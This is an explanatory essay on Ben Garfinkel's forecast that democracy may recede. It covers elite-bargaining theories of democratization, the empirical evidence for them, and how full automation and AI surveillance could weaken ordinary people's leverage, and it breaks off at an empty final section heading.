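# Ben Garfinkel's "Is Democracy a Fad?": automation and the future of democracy

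## The essay, its forecast and the long record of dictatorship

In his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel thinks democracy will probably recede over the next several centuries, for three reasons. First, nearly all states in history have been dictatorships, a word he uses loosely for any state that is not a democracy, including monarchies and rule by a small group. Second, social trends that run for a couple of centuries often reverse, so the recent spread of democracy is weak evidence that it will last. Third, one influential theory holds that democracy spread because industrial economies made the rich and powerful less hostile to it. If that is right, machines that do nearly all work could remove the conditions democracy depends on. The first two reasons form what forecasters call an outside view, a prediction based on how often similar things happened before, without a theory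 of their causes.

Garfinkel published the essay on his blog, The Best That Can Happen, on 26 February 2021. On 13 March he reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Readers there left three dozen comments, and he changed the numbers in his prediction in response to some of them. The essay won the forum's first prize for the month, worth $500, and Gertler (2021), in *EA Forum Prize*, singled out his willingness to revise the prediction in public.

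Garfinkel studies the risks of new technology and the causes of war. He is not a specialist on democracy, and he admits in the essay that he hadn't read very much about it. He was a Research Fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he recorded *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a July 2020 podcast from 80,000 Hours. In 2021 he became acting director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that left the University of Oxford that year. He is now its executive director, according to his GovAI profile, *Ben Garfinkel*.

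### What counts as a democracy

Garfinkel calls a state a "proper democracy" if its most important figures are elected, at least indirectly. A large portion of the people it rules must be able to vote, officials must count the votes more or less accurately and equally, and there must be "no truly serious funny business". This standard is undemanding today, but almost no state before the nineteenth century would have met it, if only because so few people could vote.

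The term is close to what the political scientist David Stasavage calls modern democracy in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020). Stasavage contrasts it with "early democracy", in which a complex society, such as the Roman Republic, places real constraints on its leaders and lets some people take part in government, often through discussion more than elections. Elites have a much larger role than common people. Early democracies were not extremely rare in the premodern world, though they appeared mostly where states were small and weak. Stasavage argues that they died out as societies grew, rulers found new ways to monitor what their subjects produced, and unhappy people found it harder to move elsewhere.

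How lopsided the historical record looks therefore depends on what counts as democracy. There were almost no proper democracies for about five thousand years, but the record is much more mixed if early democracies are included. One commenter on the forum gave the example of the Mongols, who chose their khans at an assembly called the kurultai. In regional contests, people voted by moving, with their animals, to the camp of the man they supported. Another commenter mentioned a hypothesis that the Indus Valley civilization was more egalitarian than its Bronze Age contemporaries in the Near East and China. In a critical review of Stasavage's book, John Keane complains that Stasavage stretches the word "autocracy" to cover every political form opposed to democracy. Garfinkel's "dictatorship" is just as broad. This doesn't undermine his forecast, which concerns only proper democracy. But because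 the term is so broad, a return to the historical norm could mean a return to many different forms of government, including some in which ordinary people would still have a say.

### Five thousand years of states

Little is known about Uruk, the Mesopotamian city that Garfinkel treats as the first state, but the most common theory is that a small class of priests ruled it. The most common objects at the site are small bowls, which many archaeologists suspect were used to ration grain to forced laborers. Monarchy emerged somewhat later, spread across the Near East and persisted in one form or another for thousands of years. States with notable democratic elements occasionally appeared elsewhere, but they tended to lose those elements when they expanded or fell under the influence of larger neighbors. Garfinkel writes that no sensible person in the year 1000 would have predicted the later rise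 of democracy.

Garfinkel's most pointed example is ancient Greece, where certain small states were "borderline-proper" democracies for a couple of hundred years (women and slaves had no vote) before the trend ended. It is less clear that it ended by itself. According to Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?*, the number of democratic city-states grew with the Athenian empire in the fifth century BCE, while Spartan power spread oligarchy. On that reading, Greek democracy depended on the fortunes of one strong state. Its decline would then be a warning about who holds power internationally, but little evidence of how long political trends last in general.

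Garfinkel relies on Polity for his account of democracy's modern rise. This dataset rates each country's government from −10 (fully autocratic) to +10 (fully democratic). The average rating has climbed over about two hundred years, with a major reversal in the middle. He thinks the broad picture is probably right but admits that some individual ratings are bizarre. For example, when he wrote, the United States had a lower rating than it did for 1845.

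He then compares this two-century rise with other social trends. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed at least tens of thousands of people, and had essentially vanished by the early eighteenth. Mummification lasted about three thousand years in Egypt, until nearly everyone there became Christian. The spread of Christianity and of Islam has not reversed after many centuries, and neither has the rise of states. Garfinkel lists examples that came to mind rather than a systematic sample. They show that a trend as old as democracy's can last or reverse, which is a reason not to be complacent, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of either outcome.

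### The forecast

In his last endnote, Garfinkel gives a probability for his forecast because he thinks attaching numbers to predictions is a good habit. He first put the chance at about 4 in 5 that, a thousand years from now, the share of people living under a proper democracy will be substantially lower than it was in 2021. The estimate assumes that individual people will still "at least sort of" exist, that there will be at least a million of them, and that they will still largely govern themselves. Four in five later felt too high to him, partly because of points that commenters had raised, so he edited the note and changed the figure to 65%, which he called his "mostly made-up credence".

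The forecast excludes futures in which humanity has died out or lost control to machines. It includes futures in which AI has transformed the world but people remain responsible for some important political decisions, perhaps only in the occasional way that American voters are responsible for what their government does. Garfinkel was unsure whether to count emulations (software copies of human minds), and saw this uncertainty as another reason not to rely on the number.

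The baseline is also imprecise. Garfinkel estimated that between 10% and 50% of people lived under a proper democracy in 2021, depending on where one draws the line. A future share of 20% could therefore be either twice the 2021 figure or less than half of it.

Garfinkel considers two possible explanations for the democratic wave. If it is mostly cultural, historical analogies suggest that it will crest and that the world will probably drift back toward its old norm within the thousand years. If it has deeper economic causes, the outcome depends on how future economies affect democracy, and he thinks the best one can assume is that they are as likely to help it as to harm it. The chance of decline is at least half in either case, so it is at least half however one weights the two explanations. This reasoning doesn't settle how far above half the estimate should be, and his revision from 80%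 to 65% stayed within that range.

In the comments he also made a much shorter-range prediction that was more favorable to democracy. He gave about a 70% chance that the average country's Polity score would be higher in 2050 than in 2021, provided that the Polity project still exists. This is consistent with his thousand-year forecast, because a trend can continue for another thirty years without lasting a thousand. Garfinkel was inclined to extrapolate the long rise over a few decades, expected poorer and less democratic countries to go on developing, and saw no sign that automation was already weakening democracy. Barring very rapid progress in AI, he did not expect it to do so for a while. The short-range prediction is also about the average across countries, while the thousand-year forecast is about numbers of people.

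### Where democracy stands now

Both forecasts date from 2021, and most indicators have since got worse. The fullest recent figures come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on thousands of country experts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Because some countries are hard to classify, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. About 26% of the world's people live in democracies, down from 50% in 2005. Only 7% live in liberal democracies, which have a strong rule of law and working checks on the executive as well as fair elections. The United States lost that status in 2025 for the first time in over fifty years, though its elections remained largely unaffected.

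How bad this looks depends on the weighting. V-Dem's main index runs from 0 to 1.

| Average of the index | Peak | Fall from peak by 2025 | Year to which the level has returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country counts equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 1995 |
| Weighted by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1978 |
| Weighted by size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

Nord and colleagues prefer to weight countries by population, since democracy is rule by the people and gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India. This gives a few large countries great influence. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, and V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. Classing it as a democracy instead would raise the share of people living in democracies from about a quarter to over two fifths. Weighting countries equally most closely matches Garfinkel's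 2050 prediction. That measure has been moving away from what he predicted, though 2050 is still a quarter of a century away.

Garfinkel wrote that reports of a global democratic recession should worry people somewhat more but not change their overall predictions by much. He had collected earlier verdicts to show how opinions about democracy's future swing. In 1984, a few years before communism collapsed in Europe, the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested that democracy might prove a brief parenthesis that was already closing. Treisman (2021), a political scientist at UCLA, was similarly calm. He found the rate of backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions where they already exist, to be historically unremarkable, and estimated an extremely low risk of democratic breakdown in the United States. That estimate is less comforting after 2025, even though V-Dem still counts the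 country as an electoral democracy. Garfinkel's warning against reading too much into a single decade still holds, but by the population measure the decline has now lasted more than two decades, about a tenth of the whole modern trend, which makes it harder to dismiss as noise.

### How much the past frequency can tell us

A rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993 gives a rough estimate of how much longer a trend will last, based on its age. Garfinkel does not use the rule, and the calculation here is only an illustration. The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's total lifespan of *T* years. The democratic trend is 200 years old, so the fraction of its lifespan that has passed is 200/*T*, and this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend will last another 1,000 years only if *T* is at least 1,200,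 which means the fraction is 200/1,200 or less. The chance of that is 1 in 6. By the same arithmetic, the state, which is some 5,000 years old, has a 5 in 6 chance of lasting another millennium.

The rule assumes that we know only the trend's age and that we are not observing it at a special moment. Anyone who knows why democracy spread, or has reason to think those causes are changing, has information that the rule leaves out. The estimate also depends on the chosen starting date. Counting from about 1900, when wide voting rights were still new, lowers it to 1 in 9.

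The rule does help with one worry that Garfinkel raises. Economies and technologies change far faster now than they did before the Industrial Revolution, so surviving two modern centuries might be more impressive than surviving two ancient ones. He replies that if change stays fast, the coming centuries will also be harder to survive, and the two effects may cancel out. Under Gott's rule they cancel exactly, because counting every modern year as ten turns 200 out of 1,200 years into 2,000 out of 12,000, which is still 1 in 6.

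The rule also measures something different from what Garfinkel predicts. It gives a one in six chance that the present wave of democracy continues unbroken, whereas he forecasts the state of the world at a single date. Democracy could decline and return before then, as it returned some two thousand years after the Greeks. Suppose, purely as a guess, that if the present wave ends, there is a 1 in 4 chance that democracy is common again a thousand years from now. The total chance that democracy is common at that date rises from 17% to about 38%. That leaves a 62% chance of decline, which is close to his revised figure, but the match depends on the 1 in 4 guess.

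It would be better to count how often centuries-long trends have reversed. One commenter pointed out that Garfinkel says they "often" reverse but never says how often, and that "often" could describe 5% of a very large set. The commenter suggested staying closer to 50/50 until somebody had looked. Garfinkel agreed that a rough database of civilizational trends would be valuable. He proposed taking a few well-documented times and places and logging the trends that historians remark on. For religion in the late Roman Empire, the list would include both the lasting rise of Christianity and the shorter-lived worship of Sol Invictus. He also noted that historians may pass over short-lived trends, particularly in older periods, so a database built from their books would make trends look more durable than they are.

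Another commenter objected to Garfinkel's reference class, the set of past cases from which an outside view takes its frequency. Garfinkel counts states, but humans lived without states for most of their existence. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that until about twelve thousand years ago, humans lived in basically egalitarian groups that made decisions together. If so, autocracy is a recent development. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki dispute Boehm's account in *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* (2022). They review evidence that many societies without agriculture were larger, more settled and more unequal than the egalitarian model allows, and argue that such variety probably goes back well over a hundred thousand years. Even if Boehm is right, it is unclear what small bands that people could leave imply for states with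 millions of subjects. Garfinkel had already granted in an endnote that hunter-gatherers tend to be egalitarian. He concluded that economic change does not always favor liberty, because farming brought states, hierarchy and slavery.

The same commenter also argued that if it is fair to exclude foragers because they had no states, it seems equally fair to exclude agrarian kingdoms because they had no industry. Democracy has been common among industrial states, so its future looks better when they are the only comparison. I find this the more damaging of the two objections, though the narrower class also has an obvious weakness.

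The set of industrial states is barely older than the democratic trend itself, and its members influenced one another, so it is closer to one long episode than to dozens of independent cases. It is also unclear whether a fully automated economy would belong in this set. Whether such an economy would resemble industrial Britain or ancient Uruk in the respects that matter for democracy depends on why industrial states became democratic, which can't be determined from how often past states were democracies.

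## How industrialization may have led elites to accept democracy

Garfinkel draws his explanation of why industrial states became democratic from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson. They start from a society in which a few rich people rule and the majority can't vote but can sometimes threaten to revolt. Elites extend the vote when the alternatives would be worse for them. Industrialization can make this more likely by reducing how much elites lose under democracy and making it more dangerous for them to refuse it.

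### The elites' choice

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, model this as a repeated game between elites and the poor. In ordinary times, the poor would lose too much in a revolt for it to be worthwhile. In a recession they have less to lose, so revolt becomes a real threat. The elites move first and can give the poor money, extend the vote or pay for an army to suppress a revolt. The poor then decide whether to rise up. A successful revolt leaves the elites with nothing, so they will always try to prevent one.

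An example with invented numbers shows how elites choose. Ten elites and 90 commoners produce an output of 100, and each group receives 50. A revolt would destroy 40 and leave the other 60 to the commoners, so they would gain 10 by revolting. Under democracy, voters levy a flat tax of 30% and share the proceeds equally among all 100 people. The tax raises 30, of which 27 goes to commoners and 3 returns to the elites. Elites end up with 38 and commoners with 62, which is more than the 60 they would get from a revolt, so they have no reason to revolt.

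Repression would cost the elites 15, or 30% of their income, and leave them with 35. Democracy takes only 12 from them, so they choose democracy. They would choose repression if it cost less than 12. Acemoglu and Robinson derive the same condition in their model, in which elites repress when the army costs each of them less than the voters would take.

Under this condition, democracy is most likely to emerge at intermediate levels of inequality. In a fairly equal society, elites can buy off the poor and keep power. In a very unequal one, they would lose so much under democracy that they prefer to pay for an army. As examples of buying off the poor, Acemoglu and Robinson cite South Korea, which redistributed half its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan, which redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared rural unrest and communism, and both countries remained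 undemocratic for decades.

### Why promises fail

In the invented case, the elites would do slightly better by handing over 11 and keeping power. Commoners would have 61, one more than a revolt would bring, and elites would keep 39. But once the danger of revolt passes, the elites can stop paying. Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, make this commitment problem the center of their theory. Commoners know that they may lose their strength, so they want a change that will outlast it. The vote is such a change because it gives them the power to set future taxes.

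Suppose that commoners can threaten revolt in only one year out of four, and that a successful revolt would bring them 60 every year from then on. In years when they can threaten revolt, the elites pay them 12, as much as the democratic tax would transfer, which raises their income from 50 to 62. In other years the elites pay nothing. Commoners then average 53 a year, less than the 60 they would get by revolting, while democracy would give them 62 every year. If they could threaten revolt in more than five years out of six, they would average more than 60 and would accept payments without the vote.

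A more permanent threat can therefore make democracy less necessary. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its scientific background to the Nobel prize, applies this reasoning to Germany in the 1880s, where the government introduced a basic welfare state without extending the vote. German workers were well organized and posed a frequent threat, so they had reason to expect the benefits to continue. The example is imperfect because German men could already vote for the Reichstag, although ministers answered to the emperor.

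The Academy also gives a simplified version of the model in which commoners can work in a productive formal economy or a less productive informal one. Let *A* be the return in the formal economy, *B* the return in the informal one, *θ* the share of informal income that elites can seize, and *μ* the share of the economy that survives a revolution. Under elite rule, commoners retreat to the informal economy, where they keep (1 − *θ*)*B*. They revolt if *μA* is larger than this amount, and elites who foresee a revolt extend the vote. Democracy arises in this model only because nobody can enforce agreements between the two sides. If agreements were binding, elites could always strike a bargain that left them richer than democracy would, so they would never democratize, whatever the value of *μ*.

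Elites may also take the vote back. Argentina made male suffrage effective in 1912 and then lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. The commitment problem now applies to voters, who can promise low taxes when a coup is likely and raise them once the threat has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson think democracy usually lasts because people build parties and unions they will fight to keep, and because the majority gains more control over the army. The Academy points out that all 27 countries classed as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020, but this comparison misses collapses between those dates, such as Germany's in 1933.

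This part of the theory matters more for Garfinkel's forecast than the part he describes, because many of the countries at issue are already democracies. A commenter on the forum told him that established democracies tend to sustain themselves. Garfinkel doubted that this tendency could preserve them for centuries after the conditions that produced them had disappeared. He also expected the causes of democracy's emergence and survival to overlap heavily.

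### What industry changed

In Garfinkel's account, voters have less to gain from confiscating elites' property in an industrial society than in a farming one. Landed elites take much of what farmers produce and contribute little, and a government can divide a large estate among the people who work it. Dividing a car factory is messier and more likely to reduce output, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad or not build it at all. Incomes also tend to be less polarized in industrial societies, which weakens demand for confiscation.

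Acemoglu and Robinson add that turmoil hurts industrialists more than landowners, because industry depends more on cooperation at work and in trade, and that forced labor, including slavery, suits farming better than industry. Landowners therefore stand to lose more from democracy and risk less by using force against it. This may be why revolutions have mostly occurred in agrarian countries, including Russia, Mexico, China and Vietnam. Elites there chose repression and lost their wealth and power when it failed.

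The table compares the base case with an invented agrarian case, in which elites receive 70 of the 100 and voters would impose a 55% tax. Repression again costs elites 30% of their income.

| Outcome | Industrial elites | Industrial commoners | Agrarian elites | Agrarian commoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revolt and no reform | 50 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Revolt | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Democracy | 38 | 62 | 37 | 63 |
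| Repression | 35 | 50 | 49 | 30 |

The landed elites choose repression. Under democracy, a group loses the tax rate multiplied by the gap between its share of income and its share of the population. The industrial elites face a 30% tax rate and a 40-point gap, so they would lose 12% of total income. The landed elites would lose 33%, because their tax rate is 55% and their gap is 60 points. The tax rate is lower when capital is hard to seize, and the gap is smaller when incomes are less polarized.

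Garfinkel also argues that industrial elites benefit somewhat from moderate redistribution, because it can fund the education their workers need. If tax-funded schools raised the elites' profits by 4, democracy would cost them 8 instead of 12.

Garfinkel's remaining points are about the danger to elites of refusing reform. Cities make it easier for crowds to gather near the centers of power, and mass armies give commoners weapons and training. Both make a revolt more likely to succeed, whereas the base case assumes that it will. If a failed revolt left commoners with 30, revolting would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above two in three.

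The effect of long supply chains is less clear. Garfinkel notes that unrest does more damage when each factory depends on many others, which should make elites more willing to compromise. But the extra damage also leaves less for rebels to win. If a revolt destroyed 55 instead of 40, commoners would end up with 45, less than they started with, so their threat to revolt would no longer be credible. Fragile supply chains probably help strikers more than revolutionaries, because a strike's damage largely stops when people return to work.

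The contrast between landowners and industrialists also has exceptions. Michael Albertus's *Landowners and Democracy* (2017) points to Britain, where a powerful landowning class ultimately supported democracy. In Prussia, landowners who were short of workers had more to lose by intimidating them at elections and were more likely to favor a secret ballot. This suggests that how much elites need workers may matter more than what they own.

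### Revolutions abroad and the right to vote

The evidence linking the threat of revolt to the vote is stronger than the evidence linking industry to the threat. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the first link in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They couldn't directly observe how frightened a government was, so they used revolutions in other countries as a signal that both rulers and opponents would have noticed. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king could follow the revolutions spreading across central Europe, and he offered the crowd outside his palace reforms that included a wider franchise.

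They counted a revolution whenever rival armed groups with substantial popular support each held important parts of a state for at least a month. They found 42 and used the 16 major ones in their main tests. In one analysis, they tracked the share of men who could vote in twelve Western European countries, controlling for fixed differences between countries, shocks common to each two-year period, income, education, urbanization and war. One more revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with an increase in that share of almost two percentage points in the short run and about 30 in the long run. In the other analysis, they examined the timing of major reforms. An extra revolution raised the odds of reform that year by 75%, which would turn a 4% chance into about 7%.

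Aidt and Jensen also calculated that a hidden cause would have to matter between 2.5 and 5.9 times as much as all the factors they measured to produce their main result by itself. The effect of a revolution was larger in countries closer to it, as one would expect if news of it frightened rulers. But revolutions came in waves, above all in 1830, 1848 and around 1917, so the evidence comes more from a few turbulent periods than from many separate cases. When Aidt and Jensen controlled for whatever was particular to each year, the effect remained but the estimate became less certain.

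The threat of revolt seems to matter outside Europe too. Aidt and Leon found a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski uses worldwide data since the beginning of representative government and concludes that governments extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats, but that women mostly gained it because parties competed for their support. The theory therefore doesn't explain how women, who are about half of today's voters, got the vote.

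It is less clear whether new voters then taxed the rich, as the model assumes. Aidt, in *Democratization and the Size of Government*, found that a wider franchise was associated with higher public spending per person in Western Europe between 1820 and 1913. Tax revenue first fell and then rose as the franchise widened, but this relationship may not be causal and differed considerably between countries. If voters demanded less than elites feared, elites may have resisted democracy more than their own interests required.

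### Armies and incomes

Mass armies give leverage to commoners, who can turn their weapons on the government or refuse to fight for it. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni's *War and Endogenous Democracy* treats refusal to fight as another commitment problem. Conscripts fight hard only if they expect a share of what they defend, and if they distrust their rulers' promises, the rulers may have to offer them the vote. In Aidt and Jensen's data, being at war was associated with a short-run increase in the franchise of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points, but war did not reliably predict when major reforms occurred. The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway stayed out of the First World War, yet all three passed reforms after the Russian Revolution. Fear of revolution is a simpler explanation for those reforms than gratitude to soldiers or the need for them.

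In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage study army sizes in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They attribute the rise of the mass army largely to railroads, which could move and supply huge numbers of men, and its decline in the late twentieth century to precise long-range weapons. This supports Garfinkel's claim that industrial technology gave ordinary men military value. However, democracy kept spreading as mass armies shrank. Mass conscription may have helped people win the vote, but democracies have evidently lasted for decades without it.

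Rich countries are more democratic on average, but rising incomes explain less of this pattern than one might expect. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared compared countries with their own pasts instead of with one another. Once they allowed for lasting differences between countries, they found no sign that growing richer made a country more democratic. This fits the theory, because doubling every income in the invented case would also double every cost and benefit, so nobody would choose differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also reports that transitions to democracy tend to follow falls in income per person, which is consistent with the idea that recessions make revolt more attractive.

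The result is more of a problem for Garfinkel's argument. He doesn't claim that income itself produces democracy, but growth has usually brought factories and cities, so one would expect growing countries to democratize more often. Aidt and Jensen likewise found little sign that urbanization or a shrinking farm sector expanded voting rights, although they did not design their study to test this. Their method also filters out changes that all of Europe shared, including part of industrialization.

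Industry and democracy may instead have a common cause in older political differences. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest that countries set out on different paths at critical moments over the past 500 years, some toward both wealth and democracy and others toward neither. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that rulers in Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industrialization because they feared it would weaken their hold on power. If politics decided which countries industrialized, industry contributed less to democracy than the statistical link between them suggests. Losing industrial conditions would then threaten democracy less than Garfinkel's account implies.

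### India, China and culture

Garfinkel admits that many cases don't fit. In his view, industrialization can't explain why India has long been a democracy while China is still a dictatorship. India adopted universal suffrage when most of its people worked on the land, and China has since industrialized without holding competitive national elections. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute democracy in most former European colonies to pressure that poor and disenfranchised people put on the colonial power. That helps explain why the British left India, but not why Indian elites kept holding elections afterwards.

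Garfinkel also thinks the framework neglects culture. Aidt and Jensen tried to measure liberal ideas roughly by counting about 370 influential liberal and radical writers by country of origin, with separate counts for those living at home and those living abroad. Neither count had a clear effect on the franchise, and the effect of foreign revolutions remained. But the number of famous authors is weak evidence of what ordinary people believed, or of whether a king thought it shameful to fire on a crowd. Garfinkel thinks the economic story captures "some respectable portion of the truth". He claims only that elite resistance affects how common democracy is, that what elites stand to gain or lose affects how much they resist, and that industrialization tended to shift that balance in democracy's favor.

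### Elites who fear the state

Ben Ansell and David Samuels, whom Garfinkel cites in an endnote, also connect democracy to industry but give the poor a much smaller part. In their account, industrialization creates a class of wealthy people who have little political power. These people worry more about rulers seizing their property than about poorer voters taxing them, so they support democracy as a restraint on the government. For example, if a government of landowners takes 15 a year from industrialists who earn 50, the industrialists would be better off under a democracy that takes 12, even if nobody is threatening to revolt.

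Evidence on inequality might distinguish the two theories, but it is mixed so far. In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ansell and Samuels argue that unequal landholding hinders democracy while income inequality can favor it, because a growing income gap often means a new business class is rising. Aidt and Jensen found instead that foreign revolutions widened the franchise more where incomes were more equal, as expected if elites fear redistribution. But they had income figures for only some of their countries, and inequality varied little among those. Both motives may have operated at once, with the middle class wanting protection and the government wanting to keep it from joining the workers.

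If workers lost their value, the elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory would have less reason to share power. The business owners in Ansell and Samuels's theory would still want protection from the state, so elections and limits on rulers might survive. But those owners would not need everyone to vote. A parliament elected only by property owners can also restrain a ruler, and Britain extended the vote to much of its middle class in 1832 but waited until 1867 for the next large extension. The owners would also turn against democracy if voters without wages demanded more than the ruler was likely to take. If the owners of the machines also controlled the government, they would not need protection from it.

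## How full automation would weaken ordinary people's bargaining power

Garfinkel expects human labor to lose nearly all its value once machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. Workers would then gain nothing by withholding their labor, and elites would have much less reason to share power. The argument depends on full automation, because automating only some jobs has usually raised wages.

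### Bread, cheese and wages

Garfinkel illustrates the difference between partial and full automation with an economy that produces only bread and cheese. People like cheese sandwiches but don't like cheese on its own. If machines take over cheese-making, demand for bakers rises, because people want bread to eat with the extra cheese. If machines take over baking too, employers have no reason to hire anyone. He thinks wages have mostly risen through two centuries of automation because there was always other work that machines couldn't do.

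Suppose 100 workers can each make one portion of bread or one portion of cheese a day. Fifty make bread and fifty make cheese, so they produce 50 sandwiches, or half a sandwich per worker. When machines can make cheese for almost nothing, all 100 workers can bake. Output doubles, and because bread is now the only scarce ingredient, a baker can earn almost a whole sandwich a day. Then someone builds a machine that bakes a portion of bread for a tenth of a sandwich. No employer will pay a baker more than that, so wages fall by about 90% even though the economy can make more sandwiches than before.

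A common reply is that people could still specialize in whatever they do least badly, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Garfinkel doubts this helps, though he admits he doesn't have a great grasp of how it applies to machines. In the example, it might keep the bakers employed, but for a wage of a tenth of a sandwich a day, which may not be enough to live on. Wages would fall less if a shortage of energy or computer chips limited the number of machines.

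One commenter on the forum doubted that AI would get that far, arguing that companies might have no economic reason to build general AI instead of narrower systems, and that mass unemployment was less likely without it. Garfinkel replied that no single system needs to be general, as long as all the systems together cover all the work. He sees no physical obstacle, since the brain is a physical object, and he thinks firms and states have strong incentives to stop paying for workers they don't need. The commenter answered that machines able to match the brain would be very expensive, and that people would still have to build and maintain the narrow systems that companies could afford. Hiring people might therefore remain cheaper for some work, which Garfinkel's point about generality doesn't rule out.

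Garfinkel also concedes that people may still prefer human athletes, therapists and priests, or may hire humans as a status symbol, much as they buy rare paintings. He would be surprised if such jobs kept most people employed. Even if they did, he would worry about democracy, because a strike by therapists would not stop an automated army or close an automated power station.

Many people could also lose their leverage without full automation. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, distinguishes full automation from "quasi-automation", in which AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers, and considers quasi-automation more likely. The remaining workers could still threaten to strike, but their interests might be closer to the owners' than to everyone else's. Companies that need only a fraction of the workforce would also have less reason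 to support public spending on schools and health.

### How close the world is to full automation

Garfinkel cited a survey in which AI researchers expected full automation to become possible within about a century and a half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer round, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2037, and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date was 2136 in the 2016 survey and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

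These dates depend greatly on the question's wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about all *tasks* instead of all *occupations*, the 50% date was 2047, about 70 years earlier, although the two milestones are nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to the time that economic deployment takes, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only feasibility in both cases. They say they don't know what explains the gap. The answers are also three years old.

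A more recent panel considered a less demanding milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects this in 2050 if it happens. The definition covers only non-physical work, and the AI may cost up to five times as much as a person. Soldiers, nurses and builders could still have jobs then. AI may progress faster than the panel forecast. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours by early May.

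Economists don't expect even very capable AI to end most work soon. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to imagine that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists forecast that the share of American adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed only about half of the fall to AI. If they are right, most adults would still have labor to withhold two decades after AI surpassed them at most tasks. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

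The current labor market is far from Garfinkel's premise of full automation. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think companies are hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off, and caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

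Other evidence also suggests small effects so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. But in *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that over half of the staff at Anthropic, an AI developer, think that by 2030 AI will be able to do at least four fifths of their current work, compared with only 5% of American workers.

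### Strikes, conscription and protest

A strike puts pressure on an employer because losing the work costs more than meeting the strikers' demands. If machines can take over immediately for less money, the employer loses nothing. Refusing conscription would likewise put no pressure on a government once machines did the fighting. People without wages would pay little income tax, so the government would have little revenue to lose if they stopped paying. It would depend instead on whoever owned the machines, unless it owned them itself.

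A crowd's power to protest, however, doesn't come from its members' jobs. Unemployed people can block a road or surround a palace just as well as employed people, and they have more time to do it. This part of Garfinkel's argument therefore depends on machines being able to suppress protests more effectively than people do. Such machines would also remove the risk to rulers that soldiers and police may refuse to fire on the crowd.

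Surveillance could weaken protest long before robots police the streets. Boix points out that dictators usually don't know who sincerely supports them. Better information lets them arrest a few organizers before a protest starts, which takes less effort than attacking a crowd and is less likely to provoke a backlash. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. Digital technology also helps protesters find one another, but Boix found little evidence that it had helped opposition movements democratize authoritarian states.

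Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested the effect of such technology in *AI-tocracy* (2023), using records of Chinese government contracts and reports of unrest since the early 2010s. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. The purchases seemed to work, since weather that favored protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. Facial recognition still relies on human police to make arrests, so the study is evidence that AI makes repression easier, but not that rulers can already do without people to carry it out.

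### When most people live on welfare

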